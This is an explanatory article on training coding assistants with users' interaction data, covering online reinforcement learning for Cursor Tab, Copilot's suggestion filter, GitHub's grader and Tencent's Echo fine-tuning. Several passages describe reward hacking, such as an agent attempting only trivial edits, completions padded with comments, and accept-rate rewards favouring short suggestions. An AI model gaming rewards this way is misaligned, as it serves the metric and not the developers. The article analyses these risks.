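# Training coding agents on their users: deployment interaction data and online reinforcement learning

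## What interaction data is and how models learn from it

Coding assistants use large language models to write and change software for developers. The simpler kind completes the line a developer is typing. A coding agent takes a request in plain words, uses tool calls to read files, edit them and run commands, and then reports back. Several companies that sell coding assistants now train the underlying models on interaction data, which are records of how customers use the products. These records consist of the user's prompts, the model's outputs and tool calls, and the user's edits, acceptances and replies.

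Suppose a developer is fixing the checkout page of a web shop, which charges the wrong tax on discounted orders. As she types, the editor suggests the rest of a line, and she presses a key to accept it. She then asks the agent to fix the tax calculation. The agent searches the code, opens four files, edits two of them and runs the project's tests. One test fails, so the agent changes its edit and reruns the tests, which pass. The developer reviews the result and undoes one of the two edits because it altered a rounding function that the invoicing code also uses. She tells the agent, with some irritation, that invoicing depends on that function. The agent tries again, and she commits the result, saving it to the project's permanent history.

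The session leaves behind an accepted suggestion, a reverted edit, two test results, an annoyed message and a commit that contains only some of the agent's lines. The test results come from the machine. The rest is implicit feedback, which a company infers from the developer's behaviour. The developer gave no explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such signals occur in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool and published the logs. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% survived into the users' commits, and users deleted most of the rest. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work at about half of all prompts. Some supplied missing information, some refused the work, and some reported that the result was broken.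 A language model assigned these labels. The sample consists of early adopters, and about 16% of sessions came from the logging company's own repository, so the rates may be quite different at a bank, for example. The dataset also omits some of the worst failures, because no log reached it when a user abandoned the agent's work altogether.

A deletion is fairly easy to interpret. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand and found that in 92 the code did not reappear in the commit in any form. It is harder to tell what it means when a user keeps code. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote practically all the committed code, against 55.9% in sessions where human and agent shared the writing. Yet an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in commits from the agent-written sessions, 0.47 per thousand added lines against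 0.15. Users who keep more may be checking less, and a company that trains on kept edits is training partly on code with flaws its users failed to notice.

### Copying a target and raising a score

In machine learning, the policy is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. When the tax request arrives, the situation is everything in the model's input, including the request, earlier messages and the files it has read. The policy might give 70% to searching for the word "tax", 20% to opening the checkout page and 10% to all other actions. Strictly, the model gives probabilities to tokens, the word fragments it writes one at a time, and a tool call is a series of tokens. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including its tool calls. A checkpoint is a saved version of the model that a company can test or deploy. It stores the model's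 weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

The reward is the number that training assigns to an action or a session, and training adjusts the policy to raise it. An edit that the user keeps might get +1 and an edit that she reverts −1. Somebody has to choose these numbers, because the checkout session doesn't determine whether the annoyed message should lower the reward as much as the reverted edit, or whether the passing tests should raise it at all once the developer has undone part of the work.

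Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given target outputs and needs no reward. Here the target could be the tax code the developer finally committed, and the input would be the state of the files when she made her request. Training then raises the probability of each token in the target, given the input and the target tokens before it.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a target. The model produces a rollout, and training makes the actions in it more probable if the reward beat some baseline and less probable if it fell short. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), takes its baseline from repeated attempts at the same task. If four attempts at the tax bug receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the two successes more probable and the two failures less probable. If all four receive the same reward, the comparison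 provides no training signal, and the agent training in *Divergent Paths* (2026) discards such groups. A live user usually asks once and sees one attempt, so a company that learns from live use needs another baseline, such as the average reward across many users' sessions. Differences between those users and their tasks then add noise to the signal.

A model can also learn different amounts from the same event, depending on the method. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Tencent, points out that a reward evaluates a response without showing how to correct it. A score of −1 for the rounding edit contains no information about the invoicing code, while the committed version contains every token of the correction. However, copying can only move a model towards what somebody wrote, while reinforcement learning can strengthen a solution that nobody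 demonstrated, as long as the model happens to produce it and it earns a high reward.

Reinforcement learning is also more sensitive to the age of its data. Data is on-policy when it was produced by the same version of the model that is now being trained. If last month's checkpoint made the rounding mistake and the current one no longer does, a penalty for that mistake teaches it very little. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which a slightly older snapshot of the model generates the rollouts, a scoring stage assigns rewards while the current model recomputes the probability of every token, and then the weights change. The update can correct for the lag by using the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one.

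With live users the lag can grow much longer, because a company must first release a checkpoint and wait for people to use it. Online reinforcement learning trains a model in repeated rounds. In each round, the company deploys the model, collects rewards for its behaviour in use, and updates it before deploying it again. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, write that they keep the rounds short partly to stay on-policy. They think stale data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

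### Labellers, simulations and users

A company that wants to improve an agent can also pay labellers to write example answers or pick the better of two attempts. The company chooses the tasks, so it can request examples of a rare programming language or of a dangerous command that seldom appears in logs, and it can ask labellers to explain their choices. Dong and colleagues note that such data is expensive to scale and limited by the knowledge of the people who create it. Labellers also don't have to keep working with the code afterwards. A labeller who saw only the two edits from the checkout session might well have approved the rounding change, because the damage was in a file that neither edit touched.

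A simulated environment is an artificial copy of a working setup, with tasks and automatic checks. An agent can attempt the same bug in it thousands of times without harming anyone, and methods like GRPO need such repeated attempts. Jackson and colleagues call this the primary way of training coding models and say it has worked very well because a computer is far easier to reproduce than a robot's physical surroundings. But the copy does not include the user, and they write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

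Developers have tried to fill that gap with a second language model in the role of the user. In *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, the simulated user receives a summary of the agent's latest turn. It stays silent by default, but it can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or tell the agent to inspect something outside the code. The team built each simulated user from a recorded session so that it would pursue what the original person had wanted. They could turn only 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into working tasks. A higher yield is possible, since they were building a test for agents, wanted high precision and kept only mature public projects. But part of the loss would be hard to avoid, because they had to reject work whose main result depended on deployments, private credentials or live services, as a good deal of professional programming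 does.

Automatic checks also can't assess explanations, which give a test suite nothing to run. In the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. If the user's next message is confused or annoyed, it provides some evidence of the explanation's quality.

Live use provides real users, the real mix of tasks and real consequences, all as a by-product of selling the tool. Unlike in a simulation, each request comes only once, the feedback is noisy, failures affect paying customers, and some customers will not want their code used for training. The agent may also learn reward hacking, which means raising its reward without serving the purpose the reward was meant to measure. For example, an agent rewarded when users keep its edits could score fairly well by attempting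 only trivial ones.

The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make the broadest argument for this kind of training in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They hold that human-written data is nearly exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Data from those actions has the advantage of improving as the agent does. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

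Silver and Sutton object in particular to rewards based on "prejudgement", where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot find strategies that the expert undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects, including effects on people. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it. By this standard, some signals in the checkout session are better than others. Accepting a completed line after a half-second glance is close to prejudgement, whereas an edit that is still in the code after the invoices have gone out has been tested in use.

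It is unclear how far Silver and Sutton's argument applies to coding, despite its confident tone. They assert that progress from human data is "demonstrably slowing" without citing a measurement. A proof checker is never wrong about a proof, but no equally reliable check exists for whether a developer got what she wanted. They propose that user feedback could continually correct the reward, but concede that this would not guarantee perfect alignment with what people want.

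### What the training costs in compute

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Two rules of thumb from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) cover most cases. Running a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2ND operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Training takes about 6ND. The extra 4ND come from the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that for each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two more of the same size, one to find the change in the layer's own weights and one to carry the error back to the previous layer.

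Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) recommends counting only these active parameters. For example, *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the model Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The formula then gives 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would make the result about thirty times too high.

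If a model of that size serves a million coding sessions of 100,000 tokens each, it processes 10¹¹ tokens, which takes 2 × 13 billion × 10¹¹ = 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. One training pass over the same tokens takes three times as much, 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates the compute for a round of reinforcement learning as the sum of these two amounts, here about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP. Some methods also run a second, reference copy of the model over the rollouts, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) includes a separate term for this. At 2 operations per parameter per token, the reference copy brings the total to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1% of the compute used in the original training run.

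The rules are approximate, and they become less accurate in long agent sessions because they omit the computation that relates each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the context. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, in a model whose internal vectors have 8,192 entries, the omitted part of a forward pass is as large as the counted part at roughly 98,000 tokens of context.

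The split of compute between running the model and training it also varies widely. In the example, every token the model processed went into training. In the set-up of *Divergent Paths*, generating rollouts took 89% of the operations and updating the weights took 11%, so the model processed about 24 tokens in rollouts for every token it trained on. With live users, the company has already used the larger share of the compute to serve its customers. Whether that share counts as training compute matters under laws that attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a threshold.

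Most of the evidence on how much agents gain from training on interaction data comes from the companies that sell them, beginning with Cursor's completion model. The better evidence comes from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions of a model and compare the outcomes. If the gains are real, a company with ten times the users may get a lasting lead, or the benefit may level off once the common situations are covered. It is also unclear whether rules that measure a model by its training compute capture this kind of training, which added about 1% to the compute in the example above.

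## Cursor Tab: learning from accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab is the completion feature of the Cursor editor. Each time a developer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts her next action, which may be completing the line or making an edit elsewhere in the project. The editor shows the prediction if the model's confidence is high enough, and she presses Tab to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. Each request has one prediction and at most one user response, so reinforcement learning is much simpler here than for an agent session with dozens of tool calls.

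Users reject most of what completion tools show them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports an acceptance rate of about 31% at JetBrains, another maker of code editors. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of about a fifth among 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot. Every rejected suggestion takes a moment to read and may break the developer's concentration.

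A better model solves only part of this problem. As Jain points out, the code sometimes contains too little information for even a perfect model to know what the user will do next. The user's state of mind matters too. Mozannar and colleagues had 21 programmers review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model predicted acceptance with 83.6% accuracy when given these labels, which an editor normally doesn't have, and 61.9% without them.

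The same team worked out when a suggestion is worth showing. The developer always spends time checking it. If she accepts, she saves the time it would have taken to write the code but may have to edit what she accepted. Showing the suggestion therefore saves time on average only if the chance of acceptance exceeds

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

Suppose a suggestion takes 3 seconds to check and 8 seconds to edit once accepted, the code would take 20 seconds to write by hand, and there is no wait. The threshold is then 3/(20 − 8), or 25%. Every suggestion has its own threshold, and the times are hard to predict. The team's best estimator explained only 13% of the variation in checking time, so they predicted acceptance alone.

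### Copilot's separate filter

GitHub Copilot used a small second model to avoid unwanted suggestions. In *copilot internals*, Parth Thakkar took apart the Copilot extension's code in 2022 and found a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 features included the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, how long ago that was, and the last character before the cursor. A closing bracket lowered the score and an opening bracket raised it, which makes sense because code that ends in a closing bracket is more likely to be complete. If the score was below 0.15, the extension did not request a suggestion, so the user saw nothing and GitHub did not have to pay to generate one. GitHub has not said what it trained the formula to predict, but Jain guesses that it was the chance of acceptance.

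These features describe very little of the code itself. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) retrained a Copilot-style formula on data from its own plugin and tested it for two weeks in a trial with 34 developers. The accept rate was 0.62%, compared with 1.42% without a filter, so the formula was removing the wrong suggestions. Another filter, a small language model that read the code around the cursor, blocked 34% of requests and kept the accept rate at 1.44%. The counts are small, at most about 220 accepted suggestions per group, and the plugin's completion models were weak.

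Cursor's developers had a similar reason for not adding a filter. The Tab model had already learned a detailed representation of the code, and they wanted to use that representation to decide when to suggest nothing as well. They therefore trained the Tab model itself to produce fewer bad suggestions. One disadvantage is that the full model has to run on every keystroke, even when it suggests nothing, whereas a separate filter can stop a request before the full model runs.

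### A reward with a threshold

Jain explains the training with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only if the user will accept it with a probability of at least 25%. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

At p = 0.4 the expected reward is +0.15, so the model does better by making the suggestion. At p = 0.1 it is −0.15, so the model does better by making no suggestion. This works for any threshold t, with a reward of 1 − t for an accept and −t for a reject. Copilot's 15% threshold would give rewards of 0.85 and −0.15. The method doesn't need a separately trained predictor of p, although Jain presumes that the model forms some internal estimate of it.

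The simplified reward ignores how much code a suggestion contains. Suppose users would accept a four-line suggestion 40% of the time but its first line alone 80% of the time. The average reward is 0.55 for the single line and 0.15 for the full suggestion, although the full suggestion may save far more work. Mozannar and colleagues saw signs of this with a model they trained to predict acceptance. For each of 164 Python problems, they used the model to rank versions of the solution cut off at every possible length. When the prompt already contained some code, the highest-ranked version stopped within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, and after a single token for at least 40. They had trained the model only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short. But GitHub reached the same conclusion from its own product, writing in *The road to better completions*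 that its early focus on accept rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

Cursor's production reward is more complicated because it accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance that the model will jump to another place in the code and make more suggestions there. Cursor has not published the formula. Rewarding size can lead to padding. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong completions padded with comments, and GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments.

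### Why each update needs new data from users

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. Such a method estimates how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the average reward, and then moves the weights in the direction that raises it. The estimate relies on the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s,θ) · R(s,a) ]

The state s is the user's code at the moment of the request, and the action a is a particular suggestion or silence. θ is the model's weights, and π(a|s,θ) is the probability that a model with those weights takes action a in state s. R(s,a) is the reward for that action. J(θ) is the average reward over all requests, and ∇J(θ) is its gradient, the rate at which J changes with each weight. E denotes an average over the states that occur in use and the actions that the current model takes in them.

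In a given state, the average reward is the sum of π × R over every possible action. Changing the model's weights changes the probabilities π but not how a user reacts to a given suggestion, so the gradient of the average reward is the sum of ∇π × R. Cursor cannot compute this sum directly because it includes the rewards of countless suggestions that no user ever saw. But ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, so the gradient is also the average of ∇ log π × R over the actions the model takes. Cursor can estimate this average from its logs, where the reward depends on whether the user pressed Tab.

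The formula treats the states as given, but they depend partly on the model, because an accepted suggestion changes the code that the next request starts from.

The average must also be over the current model's actions, because logs from an older checkpoint can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the model chooses between suggestion A, which users accept 40% of the time, and B, which they accept 60% of the time. With the 25% threshold, A earns 0.15 on average and B earns 0.35. The old checkpoint showed A 90 times out of 100 and B 10 times, but training has since moved the model to an even split. In the old logs, A earns a total of 90 × 0.15 = 13.5 and B earns 10 × 0.35 = 3.5. At an even split, the log term gives both suggestions equal weight, so an update on these logs would favour A, the worse suggestion. A hundred samples from the current model would contain about 50 of each,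 for totals of 7.5 and 17.5, so the update would favour B.

Weighting the rewards by the ratio of new to old probabilities corrects the totals. But B's total is then unreliable because it comes from only ten observations, each counted five times. The old logs also contain no data on suggestions that the old checkpoint never made.

Cursor therefore deploys each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next training step. Jain says each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day if they run without a break. At 400 million requests a day, 25 to 33 million arrive during each round, although Jain doesn't say how many of them lead to a suggestion or enter the training data. The model's behaviour must also be somewhat random. If the model never made a suggestion in some situation, its reward there would always be 0, and training could not show that users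 would have accepted one. Because of this randomness, some paying customers presumably see suggestions that the model rates below its top choice.

### What the new model gained

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. Cursor made it the default in September 2025. The 28% is probably a relative increase, since the graph's description refers to a "percentage improvement", but Jain does not explicitly say so or give the old accept rate.

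If the old accept rate was 25%, a little below the 27.5% that de Moor and colleagues cite for Copilot in 2022, then 100 old suggestions led to 25 accepts and 75 rejects. The new model makes 79 suggestions in their place with an accept rate of 32%, which gives about 25 accepts and 54 rejects. Users see 21 fewer unwanted suggestions and accept almost exactly as many as before. The number of accepts would hardly change at any other starting rate either, because 0.79 times as many suggestions at 1.28 times the accept rate gives about 1.01 times as many accepts.

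This calculation assumes that both models had the same number of opportunities to suggest something. At JetBrains, a filter that blocked around 20% of requests reduced generated completions per user by only 13.8%, because people changed how they worked once they saw fewer suggestions.

A separate filter might have achieved nearly as much. In their Copilot logs, Mozannar and colleagues could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, of which users had rejected 94.7%. For every 100 suggestions with 22.5 accepts, this would leave about 75 suggestions with 21 accepts, raising the accept rate by 26% and reducing the number of accepts by 6%. This estimate was not tested live. De Moor and colleagues tested JetBrains' filter on live users, and the accept rate rose by between 33% and 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of code that came from completions fell by between 10% and 14%, but with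 only 62 to 151 users in each group, the fall was not statistically significant. Their baseline had no filter, so it was probably easier to improve on than Cursor's previous model. They also think Cursor's method could make separate filters unnecessary, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

Jain gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals and does not describe an A/B test. The only comparison is with the previous model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The results also don't show whether users kept the code they accepted or whether it worked. Retention can be measured. The Copilot extension that Thakkar examined checked whether accepted code was still there at intervals from 15 seconds to 10 minutes, and GitHub reports 20% more "accepted and retained characters" for a later completion model. Tencent went further and trained a model on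 the code that users ended up with.

### GitHub's grader

GitHub reached similar results without training on live accepts and rejects. Its next-edit model, a Copilot feature, also predicts changes elsewhere in a file. GitHub first trained the model on pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review. That version performed worse than an ordinary language model and often suggested no edit. Pull requests omit intermediate steps and abandoned edits, and they contain almost no examples of when to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and used them for supervised fine-tuning, which produced the first version that outperformed ordinary models.

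In the reinforcement learning that followed, the reward came from a grader, a large reasoning model that scores each suggested edit against written criteria. The criteria cover how easy the change is to read on screen and whether it is correct, and GitHub's staff revise them when they notice new kinds of unhelpful edits. The grader can score many suggestions for the same piece of code within minutes, including bad ones that customers never see. It can also score the current checkpoint's output immediately, which avoids Cursor's wait for new data. But it scores an edit without working with it, and Silver and Sutton object to this kind of reward.

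In the final stage, GitHub runs A/B tests that send a small share of live user requests to the most promising candidate models. Over one summer, nearly thirty candidates failed to replace the existing model. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, treating all the changes as relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Implied number of accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
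| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Each release was compared with the model it was meant to replace, so the rows don't rank the two companies. Still, the May and November releases made much the same trade-off as Cursor's. GitHub made the May model offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained about getting too many, and the November release also had shorter prompts and faster responses, so the results can't all be credited to the grader. Cursor's figures alone therefore don't establish that learning from live users works better than learning from a good grader.

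### RLinf's open reproduction

Few organisations have the users needed to repeat Cursor's experiment. Soon after Cursor described its system, the developers of RLinf, an open-source reinforcement learning framework, tried to rebuild it. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes their modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant, which reports an accept when the user presses Tab and a reject if the user makes another edit or does nothing for ten seconds. A training service receives these reports, updates the model and sends the new weights to the service that generates the completions.

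The team could not use GRPO because each live request produced only one attempt. They instead used a version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the model's behaviour. They left out the critic, the second model that PPO normally uses to predict rewards, although this made the updates noisier.

The team lacked a large enough group of users, so for the published results a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored each completion from 0 to 10 instead. The team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 3,000 Python examples. Its average score on 1,000 test examples rose from 4.532 to 6.897, above the 6.545 of a model from the same series with 32 billion parameters.

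DeepSeek-V3.1 both provided the feedback in training and scored the test, and only the small model had been trained on its feedback. The result therefore doesn't show that the small model had become the better programmer. It does show that the training software works and that a small model can learn a judge's preferences from a few thousand examples. A later guide, RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, explains how to run the same loop with real accepts and rejects, but gives no accept rate from live users.

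## Tencent's Echo: learning from the code users end up with

When a developer rejects one of Cursor's completions, the log records the rejection but not the code she wanted instead. Dong and colleagues at Tencent try to infer what a developer wanted from the code she ends up with. Minutes after a suggestion appears, there is usually finished code where the model made it. Because the developer is responsible for that code and has a reason to get it right, the researchers treat her version as a corrected answer. Their method, Echo, uses supervised fine-tuning to train the model to produce that version directly. They tested it on code completion in CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, and published it in May 2026.

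### From one completion to one training example

Imagine that the developer of the web shop is writing the function that adds up an order, and her cursor is at the gap:

```
def order_total(items, discount):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in items)
    tax = ____
    return subtotal - discount + tax
```

CodeBuddy sends the model the text before the cursor (the prefix) and the text after it (the suffix). The model suggests `subtotal * TAX_RATE`, which wrongly charges tax on the discount. The developer accepts the suggestion and corrects it to `(subtotal - discount) * TAX_RATE`. Then she adds a line to log the tax and moves on to another file.

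Echo uses the prefix and suffix as fixed anchors. While both are still in the file and the cursor is between them, Echo treats the gap as unfinished. Once she edits another file or changes one of the anchors, it extracts the code in the gap, here the corrected formula and the log line. This also works if she ignores the suggestion and types her own code, because the editor keeps sending updated prefixes and suffixes.

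Two lines are more than she needed at that moment, so a second language model, the teacher, cuts the extracted code down to one logical step that a user could check within seconds. Here it keeps the formula and drops the log line. Dong and colleagues stress that the teacher only trims and formats the code and does not change its logic.

A verifier model then removes examples with syntax errors, inconsistent variables, malicious patterns, personal data or passwords written into the code. It also checks whether the coding model should have suggested anything. If the developer was only deleting lines or moving through the file, the target should be empty. Tencent discards examples where the target contains code but should be empty, or is empty but should contain code.

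Tencent then balances the mix of training examples. With 50,000 examples, one empty target for every ten non-empty ones worked best, and a higher share of empty targets made the model suggest code too rarely. The model easily learns to suggest nothing, so larger datasets need proportionally fewer empty targets. Tencent also reduces the number of very short targets, such as closing brackets, and of very long ones. It also cuts back on code to which a language model assigns a very low probability, because such code is often a large pasted block. This filter may also remove some of the rare, company-specific code that Dong and colleagues consider the most valuable part of the logs.

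Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to lower the loss

L = −Σ log P(cₜ | prefix, suffix, c₁ … cₜ₋₁)

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the tokens of the target, and P is the probability that the model gives to each. The first token here is an opening bracket. If the model gives it a probability of 10%, it adds 2.3 to the loss, and at 60% it adds only 0.5. The probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so raising the bracket's probability leaves less for `subtotal`, the first token of the faulty suggestion. That is the only way in which training discourages the fault. The suggestion itself does not appear in the formula, and the loss would be the same if the model had suggested something else.

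### How carefully users correct suggestions

Echo relies on users turning flawed suggestions into good code. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 53,600 edits that more than 1,100 developers made to completions they had accepted. The developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. They usually kept a completion nearly intact or deleted it altogether, and in 36% of cases their own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. If Tencent's users behave similarly, relatively few of Echo's targets are careful corrections like the one to the tax formula. Many would be the model's own suggestions, which confirm what it already does. Others would be code that the developer wrote after discarding a suggestion, from which the model could learn more.

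Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned six small models to predict the final code from a completion and the developer's first edit to it. On 15 purpose-written test problems, similarity to the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.32 for edits such as renaming a variable, but by only 0.07 for edits that changed what the code does. Edits of the latter kind were by far the most common in the real data. Echo's model sees no first edit, but the result still suggests that models learn naming and style from such data more easily than logic.

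Users may also fix only part of what is wrong. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models playing the users of a writing assistant. Some simulated users corrected everything that broke their preferences, and others only some of it. The score was how much editing a thorough user would still have to do, relative to the length of the text. For summaries, the assistant scored about 0.95 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered this to 0.54 with thorough corrections, but only to 0.93 with partial ones.

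An alternative is to train the model to prefer the edited text to its own original, which requires only that the edit was an improvement. This scored 0.83 with partial corrections but 1.08 with thorough ones, which was worse than no training. Combining the two objectives gave by far the best summaries, scoring 0.21 with thorough corrections and 0.36 with partial ones, but it had no such lead on emails. The users were simulated and were editing prose, so the results may not carry over to code. Echo trains only on the final code, but Tencent's logs also contain the original suggestions, which the preference objective would need.

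### Results from 50,000 examples

CodeBuddy had over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 completion requests a day, or about 2.73 million in total. Dong and colleagues started with the open model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and trained it further on 500 billion tokens of code. For Echo, they used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, equivalent to about 1.8% of one day's requests.

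Many requests yield no example, because consecutive requests often concern the same gap and the checks reject many of the rest. But if only one request in twenty led to a good example, CodeBuddy would still collect 136,500 a day, nearly three times what the training used. A product with a tenth of the users would need about four days to collect 50,000 examples. Curation therefore limited the size of the set, not the volume of use. Dong and colleagues say they kept the set fixed so they could test changes quickly and compare them fairly. The training also took very little compute. Even at 4,000 tokens per example, one pass over the set would cover 0.04% as many tokens as the earlier training on code.

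The baseline in the table is a model fine-tuned on conventional human-written data. The "AI-written share" is the proportion of all code in a session that the model wrote.

| Users | Accept rate, baseline | Accept rate, Echo | AI-written share, baseline | AI-written share, Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud staff | 25.7% | 35.7% | 35.2% | 38.3% |
| External, all languages | 25.01% | 37.55% | 36.05% | 40.58% |
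| External, Python | 24.80% | 41.78% | 41.30% | 46.83% |
| External, Java | 28.59% | 38.26% | 31.84% | 38.98% |
| External, C/C++ | 25.30% | 39.35% | 47.67% | 49.03% |

The accept rate rose much more than the AI-written share. Among Tencent's staff, the accept rate rose by a relative 39% and the share by 9%. If staff wrote about as much code in total as before, the model must have suggested roughly 22% less code, since 1.09/1.39 ≈ 0.78. The same calculation gives 25% less for external users. So the Echo model probably makes fewer or shorter suggestions, as one would expect after training on targets cut to a single step. The rise in the accept rate also poorly predicts the rise in the share. In C and C++, the accept rate rose by 14 percentage points and the share by little more than one, while in Java they rose by about 10 and 7 points.

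Part of the gain may therefore come from showing fewer suggestions, as with Cursor Tab. But at Tencent the share of code that came from completions also rose, for both groups of users. The filter that de Moor and colleagues tested raised the accept rate but not this share, so the rise at Tencent is the best evidence that Echo also improved the suggestions.

Accept rates from different products are not comparable. *Diff Diffusion* (2026), which describes a live test of another edit-prediction model, leaves out suggestions that were displayed too briefly before users rejected them, which raises its accept rate. Even the internal and external versions of CodeBuddy record their statistics slightly differently, so the table doesn't show that Echo worked better for external users than for Tencent's staff.

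### What else could explain the improvement

The internal figures come from a curve covering five months, during which Dong and colleagues kept revising the extraction, the teacher's trimming, the verification and the mix of examples. They don't report how much each change contributed. They say they used A/B tests to choose the mix, but they publish none comparing the Echo model with the baseline, and they don't say how many external users there were. Users may also have got used to the tool in that time, and Tencent may have changed the editor extension.

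Changes to the editor can have large effects. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a series of randomised tests at Microsoft. In one, both groups had the same model, but for one group the editor stopped showing ignored suggestions again in a different form. Users in that group dismissed 22% fewer suggestions. Microsoft also needed 24 candidate models to find two good enough to release. The steady rise in Tencent's accept rate is easier to explain if the curve includes only versions that had already done well in testing.

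The external results are harder to dismiss, because a model trained on the work of Tencent's staff improved suggestions for people with other projects and coding styles, in every language reported. It can't simply have memorised the staff's variable names. Dong and colleagues conclude that the model learned to follow developers' intentions in general. This is plausible, but it weakens their claim that private business logic in the logs gives the product's owner a "strategic moat" against competitors. If private logic had produced most of the gain, the gain should have been much smaller for outsiders. General habits, such as where to end a suggestion, explain the results better, and a competitor's model could probably learn those from its own users.

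### The scaling test

Dong and colleagues also call their method an "inexhaustible data engine". As evidence, they varied the number of Python examples from 30,000 to 200,000. Performance generally improved with more examples, with some exceptions that they attribute to unstable training, and they saw no plateau. They tested only Python because they had limited access to GPUs.

The offline evaluation of Echo used BLEU, a score for how many short runs of tokens an output shares with a reference answer. BLEU does not test whether code works. If the reference is `(subtotal - discount) * TAX_RATE`, a version with a plus sign instead of the minus is wrong but matches six of the seven tokens. A call to an existing function, `discounted_tax(order)`, could be correct but match only the two brackets. The benchmark also came from real use of the product, so some of the improvement may come from imitating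 more closely how these particular users write.

Offline scores may not predict how users respond to a model either. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* compares five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 live experiments. None of the correlations it shows was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each correlation used at most ten experiments, so the analysis could have missed a real relationship, but the result gives little reason to trust an offline curve alone.

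The engine and the moat are also arguments about what might happen at a much larger scale than the experiment covers. Even 200,000 examples correspond to only 7% of one day's requests, so the experiment cannot show whether a second day or a second year of data would add much to the first. The paper doesn't compare products with more and fewer users either.

### Quick fixes and other poor targets

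A developer in a hurry might type `subtotal * 0.2` to get a demonstration working and then open another file. That code is valid and contains no secrets, so it could pass all of Echo's checks and become the training target. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that users leave "quick hacks" behind and say that a future version needs an automated judge of quality. They still call the extracted code verified, although the pipeline they describe doesn't run or test it.

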